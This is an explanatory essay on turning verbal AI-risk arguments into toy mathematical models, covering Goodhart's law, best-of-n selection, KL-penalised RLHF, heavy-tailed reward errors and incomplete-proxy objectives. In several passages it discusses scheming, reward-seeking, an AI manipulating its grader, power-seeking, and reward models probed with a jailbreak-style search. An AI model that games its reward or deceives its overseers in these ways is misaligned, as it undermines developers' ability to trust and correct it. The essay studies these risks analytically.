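# Turning verbal arguments about optimisation pressure into toy models: what the mathematics revealed

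## What it means to turn a verbal argument about optimisation into a toy model

Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest on some measure. Developers make AI systems by optimisation, and much of the worry about advanced AI began as verbal arguments about what strong optimisation does. The oldest of these is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it from Charles Goodhart's remark about monetary economics, through a rewording by Keith Hoskin, to Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular. Another is the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as survival and power, because these make almost any goal easier to reach. A third argument is that many goals would lead a system to behave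 well on its training data, and most of them are not the one its designers intended, so a well-behaved system probably has some other goal. This is a counting argument, an inference that a property is likely because more possibilities have it. The most alarming version of the conclusion is that the system is scheming, which means it behaves well in training in order to keep or gain the power to pursue other goals later.

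All three arguments are plausible, but they are vague about the same three things. The first is optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a process selects for a high score. A school that glances at its exam results once a year and a school that sacks teachers over them have both made the results a target, but nobody expects the same damage in both. The second is what "most" means. Somebody has to decide how to weight the possible goals, and the answer can change with the weights. The third is the limit on an agent's ability. Power is useful only to an agent that can get it, and scheming requires a system that understands its own training. Ability also matters for bad targets. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a flawed objective that leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe can still be useful to an agent with tighter constraints.

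A toy model is a mathematical system simplified to isolate one mechanism. Writing one means filling the gaps in the verbal argument, because no calculation can start until the pressure is a number and "most" has a definition. Evolutionary biologists have worked this way for about a century. Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014), in *Not Just a Theory*, call the result a proof-of-concept model and compare it to an experiment, though it tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises rather than whether a hypothesis fits the data. In writing the premises down, the modeller often finds one that nobody had noticed.

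### Hiring by test score

Suppose a firm wants to hire people who will do a job well but can observe only their scores on an entrance test. Job performance is the true objective, what the firm wants, and the test score is the proxy, the measurable stand-in that it optimises. Similarly, AI developers may train a model to predict the next word of a text when they want a helpful and accurate product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these aims only partially align.

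High scorers do tend to be better workers, but the highest scorer is not necessarily the best worker. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a positive correlation among ordinary cases does not establish that the policy which maximises the proxy also maximises the target. (A policy is a rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses its actions, such as "take the top scorer" or "draw a name from a hat".) The same analysis adds that not every proxy turns harmful under pressure.

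If n people apply and the firm takes the top scorer, it is doing best-of-n sampling. With a language model, this means drawing n outputs and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. The number n is the simplest measure of optimisation pressure. Suppose that a score is skill plus luck, that the two are independent, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. The top scorer out of ten will then be, on average, about 1.1 standard deviations better at the job than a random applicant. The figure rises to 1.8 for a hundred applicants and 2.3 for a thousand. On average, half of the winner's margin is luck however many people apply, but the firm still gains by advertising more widely.

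Luck may instead have a heavy tail, with extreme values more common than any exponential decay allows, perhaps because a few applicants have seen the test in advance. A very high score then mostly reflects extreme luck, and beyond some point a larger pool no longer brings in better workers. If skill and luck are linked in certain ways, the winner's skill falls as the winning score rises. This regime, in which raising the proxy further lowers the true objective, is called overoptimisation.

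Counting candidates works only where selection consists of drawing and picking. A more general gauge is the KL divergence, which measures how far an optimised policy has moved from its starting policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Here the starting policy π_ref is the hat and the new policy π is the top-scorer rule. For each sort of applicant, we divide the probability of getting the job under the new rule by the probability under the hat, and take the logarithm. We then average over the people the new rule hires. An average of zero means nothing has changed. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-two logarithms. For best-of-n, researchers have long used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for ten candidates and 5.9 for a thousand.

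*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. The paper's counterexample amounts to a pass/fail test that half of all applicants pass. Once the pool contains one pass, further applicants add nothing, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each possible output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n draws. An earlier derivation left that condition unstated, and several later papers treated the formula as exact. The mistake probably matters little for long free-form answers, which rarely repeat, but it could matter a lot for yes-or-no questions.

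Unlike the firm in the example, developers of language models have no ready-made test for "a helpful answer", so they build one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it, people rank pairs of outputs and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The developer then tunes the language model to maximise the expected predicted reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, which penalises moving too far from it. The exact solution multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β therefore means more optimisation pressure. In experiments, researchers often replace the human judges with a large "gold" reward model so that they can measure the "true" objective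 at any point and compare it with the proxy.

An applicant can also study the examiner instead of the subject. The AI counterpart is reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what the grader will reward and acting on that.

Hiring is a single choice, whereas arguments about power concern choices that open or close later ones. The usual model for those is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves between states by its actions and collects reward as it goes, typically with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a recruiter can appoint Ann today, or let her go and choose between Bea and Carl tomorrow, with no discount. Whether it is better to wait depends on how the recruiter ranks the three candidates. Bea or Carl comes first in four of the six possible rankings, so most goals favour keeping the options open.

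The count gives each of the six rankings the same weight. A weighting over possibilities is called a measure, and without one, "most" and "typical" have no meaning. If nine in ten recruiters rank Ann first because she can start today, then most recruiters should not wait, even though the candidates and the six possible rankings have not changed. The best-known theorems about power-seeking rely on a much larger version of the same count.

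### Possible, typical, predicted

A modeller can try to show that an outcome is possible, that it is typical under a stated measure, or that it will occur in a given system. These conclusions need different evidence, and much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

A toy model can show that something is possible with a single example. The economist Thomas Schelling placed circles and triangles at random on a grid, with one rule that a piece moves if fewer than a third of its neighbours are of its own type. The grid soon sorts into separate clusters, even though the rule would let every piece stay in a mixed area. The model refutes the claim that segregation must come from a wish for it, though it does not show that any real city became segregated in this way. Similarly, one clear case in which maximising a respectable proxy ruins the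 true objective refutes the belief that respectable proxies are always safe.

Sjölin Wirling challenges even this modest use in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, objecting to the common view that a toy model reveals a real possibility if its world is coherent and credible. Novels can be coherent and credible too, and some of them describe impossible things, such as police who arrest murderers based on visions of the future. Background knowledge has to rule out the impossible cases, and which knowledge is relevant depends on the sense of "possible". This matters a great deal for AI, because an agent that plans perfectly over every future contradicts no theorem but may still be impossible to build.

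To call an outcome typical, one needs a measure, a proof that the outcome holds across most of it, and a reason to think the measure resembles the process that produces real systems. The proof usually takes the most ingenuity, but disputes are usually about whether the measure is justified. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) raises this problem for the power-seeking results, because most of that research assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can substantially influence which goals a model ends up with. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) imagines meeting an old lady who needs help to cross the street. One could rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of reassigning one's values among those options would favour a crime. Having many crimes on the list does very little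 to make one likely, because people do not get their values by random reassignment. This is a strong objection to inferring a probability directly from a count. It leaves open whether training shapes an AI system's values as reliably as upbringing shapes most people's, which counting cannot settle.

Predicting what a given system will do takes measurements on that system, or on systems enough like it. For example, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines the suspicion that reinforcement learning against a grader is the main cause of reward-seeking. There are theoretical reasons to expect that, since tracking the grader helps a model score well under almost any reward. The paper tests the idea on four checkpoints from one real training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. If the suspicion is right, later checkpoints should be more sensitive than earlier ones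 to their beliefs about the grader. This test gives direct evidence about o3, and weaker evidence about models that other developers train differently.

Occasionally a toy model also predicts well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reduced RLHF to something very close to the hiring example: using pairwise comparisons to choose among candidates whose true values are independent draws from a bell curve. If σ is the spread of the true values and K is the permitted KL divergence, which measures optimisation pressure, then the average gain over a blind choice is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. The best choice of t makes this bound σ√(2K), so quadrupling the pressure only doubles the bound. A separate argument shows that the data also limit the gain. With M comparisons, performance grows roughly as the square root of whichever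 is smaller, K or log M, so pressure beyond log M adds nothing and risks overoptimisation. They then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model as judge, and the law accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Because the judge was also a network, this fit concerns the gold model's scores and only indirectly what people want.

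Such successes are rare because most models of AI goals are free-standing, meaning that they don't belong to a well-tested theory. Nobody has such a theory of which goals a neural network acquires in training. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, write that we can learn how something does happen from a toy model that belongs to a well-tested theory, but that a free-standing one is sometimes best read as an account of how it could happen.

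### What to ask of a formalised argument

In *Models in biology* (2014), the systems biologist Jeremy Gunawardena describes a model as a machine for deducing conclusions from assumptions. If the deduction is sound, anyone who accepts the assumptions must accept the conclusions, so readers of a free-standing model should ask whether they believe its assumptions.

Some of a model's assumptions deserve more suspicion than others. Servedio and colleagues distinguish critical assumptions, which express the hypothesis itself, from exploratory ones, which are worth varying, and logistical ones, which keep the mathematics manageable. Telling them apart is harder than it looks. In the hiring example, the bell curve seems purely logistical, but replacing it with a heavy tail reversed the advice about advertising more widely.

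A model can also leave out what is in dispute. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) illustrates this with a dialogue in which Alice has built a rocket and aimed it at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A model that gets much of the physics wrong may still be good enough to test Bob's objection, but not if its Moon is stationary. Likewise, a model in which an agent has two buttons marked "help" and "harm" cannot test the worry that nobody can specify help and harm precisely. The paper treats the claim that "virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in extinction" as a statement about a limit, not a forecast or an estimate of how much optimisation would be too much. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with every feature the extinction argument requires would be too complex for anyone to solve, in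 which case researchers would have to use toy models to test the argument one piece at a time.

For each piece, there are four things to find out: what was claimed, what had to be assumed to prove it, whether anyone has tested that assumption, and how much of the claim is left. Servedio and colleagues give an example from biology where the answers are unusually clear. W. D. Hamilton proposed that animals could evolve to help their neighbours indiscriminately if those neighbours were likely to be kin, and that staying close to one's birthplace would make this more likely. For years biologists took it for granted that staying close was enough, tacitly assuming that relatives who live side by side do not compete with each other. When Peter Taylor included this competition in a simple model, it exactly cancelled the benefit of having kin nearby. A narrower form of Hamilton's idea survived, in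 which limited dispersal can favour altruism or work against it, depending on factors such as age structure and whether the young disperse before or after they breed. Fieldwork is needed to find out which of those conditions hold in a given species.

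## Goodhart's law as selection on a noisy measure

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. A central bank might notice that inflation follows growth in the money supply, set a target for money, and then find that the link has weakened. In 1996 Keith Hoskin extended the remark to every measure that becomes a target. A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities, gave it the wording most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree: the more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student. The idea may be older, since versions of Campbell's law, a similar saying about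 social indicators, date from 1969.

All these sayings are about the measure, but arguments about AI usually depend on the further claim that the goal behind the measure suffers. A measure can lose its correlation with the goal while the goal keeps improving, and the goal can stop improving without getting worse. Unlike the sayings, a mathematical model has to distinguish these outcomes.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

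*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart failures into four types. In the regressional type, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player.

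In the extremal type, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design limit, so the usual relation between measured wind and damage fails in the worst storms. The relationship may also have always been a simplification, like a straight line that fits a short stretch of a curve. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because there is no sign of them in the ordinary range.

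Causal failures come from changing the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) suggests a version for language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score length, and selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

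The adversarial type needs a second agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. An AI system that manipulated its grader would be another example. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the patterns they had measured might not hold for stronger models.

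The mathematics is much more developed for some of the four types than for others. Manheim and Garrabrant attach a "simple model" to most of their subtypes, but it is usually a single equation or causal diagram from which they derive little. For the adversarial type, they sketch a regulator whose measure is its goal plus some quantity X. An agent that knows this can favour candidates in which X correlates with the agent's own goal. When the regulator later selects high scores, it also selects high X, which serves the agent's goal. The regressional type, by contrast, has a full theory. This theory also covers part of the extremal type, because changing the shape of the noise is enough to make a measure fail only at the extremes.

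### Bell-shaped errors

Let a candidate's score be M = V + E, where V is the true value and E is an independent error. Both follow bell curves with an average of zero. The expected true value of a candidate who scores m is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid M=m]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\;m$$

To see why, call the fraction k and split V into kM and a remainder R = V − kM. The covariance of R with M is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(E)), which is zero by the choice of k. Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the score gives no information about R. Since R averages zero, the best estimate of V given a score of m is km.

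In the hiring example, value and error have the same variance, so k is a half. If that variance is one, scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24, so the winner among 1,000 applicants scores about 3.24 × √2, or 4.6. The winner's expected value is half that, which is the 2.3 given earlier. With a million applicants, the winner scores about 6.9 and has an expected value of about 3.4.

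The gap between score and value is the regressional effect, and it grows with the number of candidates. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes", which here means halving every score before believing it. Halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the correction improves the forecast without changing the choice, and the top scorer was already the best bet. (If some candidates' scores are noisier than others', each needs its own correction, and then the order can change.)

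Strathern's sentence is true in this model. The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all candidates, but only 0.38 within the top tenth by score and 0.25 within the top thousandth, so the score becomes less useful for distinguishing the candidates that remain. The winner's true value still rises with every increase in pressure, so the model does not support the stronger claim that optimising a measure eventually harms the goal.

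### One wild error in a thousand

Now suppose that only the tail of the error changes. The test measures 999 in every 1,000 candidates exactly and gives the remaining one an upward error, drawn from a distribution so wide that any such error puts the candidate above all those measured exactly. If several candidates get such errors, the one with the largest error is selected.

With n candidates, the chance that nobody has a wild error is 0.999ⁿ. If nobody does, the firm gets the best candidate in the pool. Otherwise it gets whoever had the largest error, and because errors are independent of value, that person's true value is zero on average, the same as a random applicant's. The expected true value of the winner is therefore 0.999ⁿ times the expected highest true value among n candidates.

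| Candidates | Chance of no wild error | Average highest true value | Expected true value of winner | The same, if all other scores carry ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 1.54 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 2.51 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 3.24 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 3.85 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The final column adds back the bell-shaped error from the previous model, which lowers the numbers but doesn't change the pattern. Without that error, the best pool size is between 100 and 200. In larger pools, an extra candidate who beats all the others improves the result only slightly, whereas a wild error wipes out the whole gain from selection. The firm eventually ends up with an average applicant, so it does no better or worse than if it had chosen at random.

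Checking the test beforehand might not help much. A firm that audited 100 random applicants would have a nine-in-ten chance of finding every score exact. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, put this in general form. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at the u-th quantile of the scores. The expected true value of the best of n is then

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{\,n-1}\,du$$

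The weight nuⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the highest scores as n grows, and at n = 64 about half of it lies in the top one per cent. A defect that affects only the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until n approaches 1/δ. Results that rise up to n = 1,000 can therefore still fall by n = 10,000.

### Weak and strong laws

The wild errors above are an exaggerated version of a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead analyse standard families of distributions, again with an error independent of the goal. They keep only the top fraction of candidates by score and examine how the correlation between score and goal within that group changes as the fraction shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to zero and strong if it turns negative.

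When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold, and the expected goal stops rising. This happens because an exponential variable is memoryless, meaning that if it exceeds some level, the expected excess is the same however high that level is. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, but poor and good candidates who pass it do so by the same average margin, so their scores no longer indicate which of them is better.

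With a power-law error, the expected excess over a level grows in proportion to that level. If the error's density falls as x to the power −β, a candidate of true value g who clears a high bar m exceeds it by (m − g)/(β − 2) on average. This margin is larger when g is smaller, so within the selected group worse candidates have higher scores on average, and score and true value are negatively correlated. As pressure increases, the expected goal first rises and then falls back to the average of the whole pool, as in the table.

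If the goal has a power-law tail too, the outcome depends on how its tail compares with the error's, which the verbal law leaves out. When the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation within the selected group approaches one as selection gets stronger, so the measure improves. This would happen if a few applicants really were hundreds of times more productive than the rest, because an extremely high score would then usually be deserved. When the error's tail is heavier, the measure eventually fails, but perhaps only under extreme selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the correlation turns negative only around the top one in four million.

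Ordinary correlation is a poor guide to how strongly one can select on a measure before it fails. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results suggest that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 may become counterproductive when one keeps less than about the top 14 per cent. Safely keeping only the top one per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. For bell-shaped errors, their corresponding rule implies that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 still works down to roughly the top one in 50 billion.

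A heavy tail can also develop where there was none at the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a platform that adjusts its recommendations to a user's replies, while the recommendations gradually shift the user's tastes. They drew 100,000 settings of the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the setting it ranked highest scored only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. The differences between measure and goal appeared heavy-tailed, apparently because of the feedback between algorithm and user. The simulation is very simple and mainly shows that such feedback can produce the problem.

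### Why staying close to the starting model may not help

RLHF uses a KL penalty in the hope that a policy close to its starting point cannot exploit the reward model's errors very badly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this hope can fail completely if rewards under the starting policy have a heavy tail. In that case, for any average reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy achieves that reward within that budget.

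The proof gives a recipe. Choose a very high reward t, and raise the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward rises by roughly c or more. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{reward}>t)}$$

Suppose that the chance of a reward above t is t⁻³, and that c is 10. The KL divergence is about 0.15 nats when t is 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats when t is a million. In the second case, the policy gives its usual answers 99,999 times in 100,000 and gets a reward above a million the other time. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e⁻ᵗ, the KL divergence would stay near 10 nats however large t became.

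Kwa and colleagues also proved that if true value has a light tail under the starting policy, any policy within a tiny KL divergence of it has nearly the same average true value. A policy can therefore earn an enormous reward and be no more useful than the model the developers started with. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, and this part of the argument does not assume that error and value are independent. A companion theorem, which does assume independence, covers simple selection above a threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected true value returns to its original average as the threshold rises.

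The result reverses when the error has light tails and is independent of true value. As before, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β). Since reward is value (V) plus error (E), this factor is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(E/β). Because V and E are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. The developers therefore get exactly the true value that a perfect reward model would give them at the same β. If value has no upper limit, they can raise it indefinitely by weakening the penalty. Strictly, the argument needs error tails thinner than any exponential, because with an exponential error no optimal policy exists once β is small enough.

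The catastrophe theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would grow together, which might allow true value to grow as well. They also point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe. But bounding creates other problems. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

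*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that with best-of-n sampling, by contrast, the winner's reward grows no faster than a power of log n for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards that excludes power laws. For these rewards, best-of-n therefore can't produce a huge reward with almost no KL divergence. True value can still fall back to its average, as it does in the table, and bounding the scores doesn't prevent this here. As Gui and colleagues note, best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the winner unchanged.

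### When the error depends on the value

The reassuring results for light tails all assume that error and value are independent, which is probably false in practice. A reward model may be accurate about ordinary answers and erratic about bizarre ones, and a measure that leaves out something people care about will have larger errors when that thing is affected.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. They begin with a value and an error that are jointly Gaussian with covariance c. The expected true value above a high threshold m is then approximately

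$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid M>m]\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)+2c}\;m$$

At c = 0 this has the same coefficient as the earlier formula. The numerator is the covariance between value and score, so if the two are jointly Gaussian and positively correlated among ordinary candidates, more pressure always helps, even at the highest scores. The correlation within the selected group still goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it the benign form of the law when the measure loses its information but the goal keeps improving.

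They also redefine the other forms in terms of the goal itself:

| Form | Definition of 2024 | Definition of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | (none) | Correlation goes to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Correlation goes to zero | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Correlation turns negative | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

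The change matters when the errors are independent and follow a power law and the goal is light-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang counted that case as strong, but under the newer definition it is weak, because the goal falls back to its average but no lower. The newer terms are more useful for arguments about AI, where the worry is the outcome rather than a correlation coefficient.

Majka and El-Mhamdi then construct a case that is strong in the new sense. The goal has an exponential distribution with a minimum of zero and an average of one, the error has a power-law tail, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As the threshold rises, this link between error and goal drives the expected goal towards zero. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which reverses the pattern for independent errors, but this comparison depends on measuring pressure by the height of the threshold.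 The fraction of candidates above the threshold shrinks at the same rate as the expected goal, so keeping the top thousandth gives an expected goal of about 0.001 whatever the tail's exponent.

Such links can ruin a measure even when every error is bell-shaped. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard bell curve and the measure is exact, except for candidates within one standard deviation of the average, whose scores carry a lot of unbiased noise. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from this noisy band. As selection pressure grows, the winner's expected true value should approach one, the top of the band, because better candidates within the band are more likely to get an extreme score. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero. With either limit, unlimited selection on the measure fails to pick out the excellent candidates, even though their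 scores are exact.

Gui and colleagues prove the general result that if the noise is Gaussian but its spread depends on true value, best-of-n converges on whichever true value has the noisiest scores, because at extreme scores a wider spread outweighs any advantage in the average. If the worst candidates have the noisiest scores, best-of-n ends up selecting them and does worse than a random draw. In the team's simulations, selecting by four of six measures that were noisiest at low values gave worse results beyond some n. The largest drop ended below a random draw, and one of those four measures had a ranking accuracy of 0.83.

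For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the turn comes. Let right answers have the higher average score, with μ_c against μ_w, and let wrong answers have the wider spread, with σ_w against σ_c. Best-of-n improves at first, because averages dominate in small samples. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at around n* samples, where

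$$\ln n^{*}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}$$

This is only a rough scale for the optimum, but it is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. When the averages are one point apart, the turn comes at about 7 samples if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and at about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses a distribution's largest values to estimate how heavy its tail is. Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings. The results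 for Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

Since random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the team also searched for high-scoring strings with a technique developed for breaking models' safety training. The best string it found was so improbable that using it one per cent of the time would require a divergence of over 13 nats, more than taking the best of a million outputs, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Occasionally using a high-scoring string therefore wouldn't lead to catastrophe with this reward model, unless the search missed a much better one, which is possible with more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings to try.

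If error were also independent of value, the light tails would mean that extra optimisation pressure never hurts, yet Gao and colleagues had measured overoptimisation in language models. Kwa's team thinks the most likely explanation is that error and value are dependent, though it cannot rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

Later measurements mostly support the explanation from dependence. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, applied a version of the Hill estimator to the scores of 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts, and found tails ranging from light to heavy depending on the prompt. But the scores are bounded, and they use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score near the maximum, so the result does not bear directly on Kwa's theorem. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and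 programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, the pattern that makes best-of-n fail without a heavy tail. As n grew, accuracy kept rising in some settings and levelled off or fell in others.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt, and compared how often answers in the top eighth of scores were correct with how often all answers were. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top answers were correct at least as often as answers overall. The six failures were all in writing code. The spread of the high scores, which can be measured without knowing the right answers, predicted no better than chance where a limit on n would help. This suggests that looking only at the tail of the reward, as Kwa's team had to, misses most of what matters. In three of the six failures,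 choosing the highest-scoring program was worse than choosing one at random, however many programs there were to choose from. One of those three reward models was a 7-billion-parameter Starling, apparently the same one whose scores for ordinary text had looked safely light-tailed.

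## Objectives that leave something out, pursued by a capable agent

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned too. His wish left out something else he wanted, which is a different problem from the random error in the last section. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the story to introduce a common worry that an agent will sacrifice whatever its objective omits, and that a sufficiently capable agent will do so catastrophically. The first claim is almost trivial given one assumption about resources. The second depends on how much people mind the sacrifice and how much the designer can tell the agent in advance.

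### Attributes that share a budget

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes. People's true utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint function C also rises with every attribute and must stay at or below zero, so the attributes draw on the same limited resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer writes a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes, and the agent then changes the world step by step, within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

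Suppose the agent settles in a state where some omitted attribute is above its floor. Lowering that attribute a little would free resources that the agent could use to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum. Therefore, if the agent settles anywhere, every omitted attribute is at its floor.

This proof depends on the shared constraint. If each attribute had its own budget, lowering one would free no resources for the others, and the agent would have no reason to change the ones its objective omits.

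The floor may also be a tolerable place to end up. Take two attributes with a + b = 2, start at a = b = 1, and let the proxy be a alone. The agent moves everything from b to a, whatever people think about it. What they lose depends on their utility:

| True utility | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 1.99 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| √a + √b | 2 | 1.93 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| ln a + ln b | 0 | −0.29 | −3.9 | no lower limit |

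The agent behaves the same way in all three rows. In the first, the two goods are perfect substitutes, so the omission does no harm. In the second, people would rather have a mixture but can live without b, and they lose 29 per cent. The proxy leads to a catastrophe only in the third, where b is indispensable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a general condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy drives utility down. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level u, optimisation eventually takes utility to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If it fails, there is some incomplete proxy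 that an agent can push to its maximum while utility keeps returning to a decent level.

The utility a + b fails the compactness condition because the states with a + b between u and 2 form an unbounded strip. The square roots fail the condition on the floor because b cannot go below zero and zero isn't terrible. The theorem strictly covers only utilities defined for all real numbers, where worse outcomes come from lower floors. With the logarithm, the whole drop instead happens as b approaches zero. Because the necessary floor depends on u, the theorem does not imply that leaving something out is ruinous in any particular world. To find out whether it is, someone has to check how low the omitted attribute can go and how bad that would be.

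Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system that recommends content, shows a milder failure than their theorem describes. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started, and the same happens with every other pair of attributes. But if the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, those two end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, giving a total utility of 14.1, compared with a best possible 20. Because the attributes are squared, negative values also count towards the limit of 100, which breaks the theorem's assumption about the constraint and keeps the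 loss small.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to forbid the agent to change any attribute outside the proxy. If the proxy is the true utility with the omitted attributes held at their present values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the two-attribute example this leaves the agent with nothing to do, because the budget is already spent and a can grow only if b shrinks. The remedy helps when some resources are unused or when trading one of the proxy's attributes for another would raise utility. It also requires the agent to protect things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

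The other remedy is to let people change the proxy, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the agent might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only defence is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the agent is efficient, meaning that everything it takes from the omitted attributes goes into the proxy's attributes.

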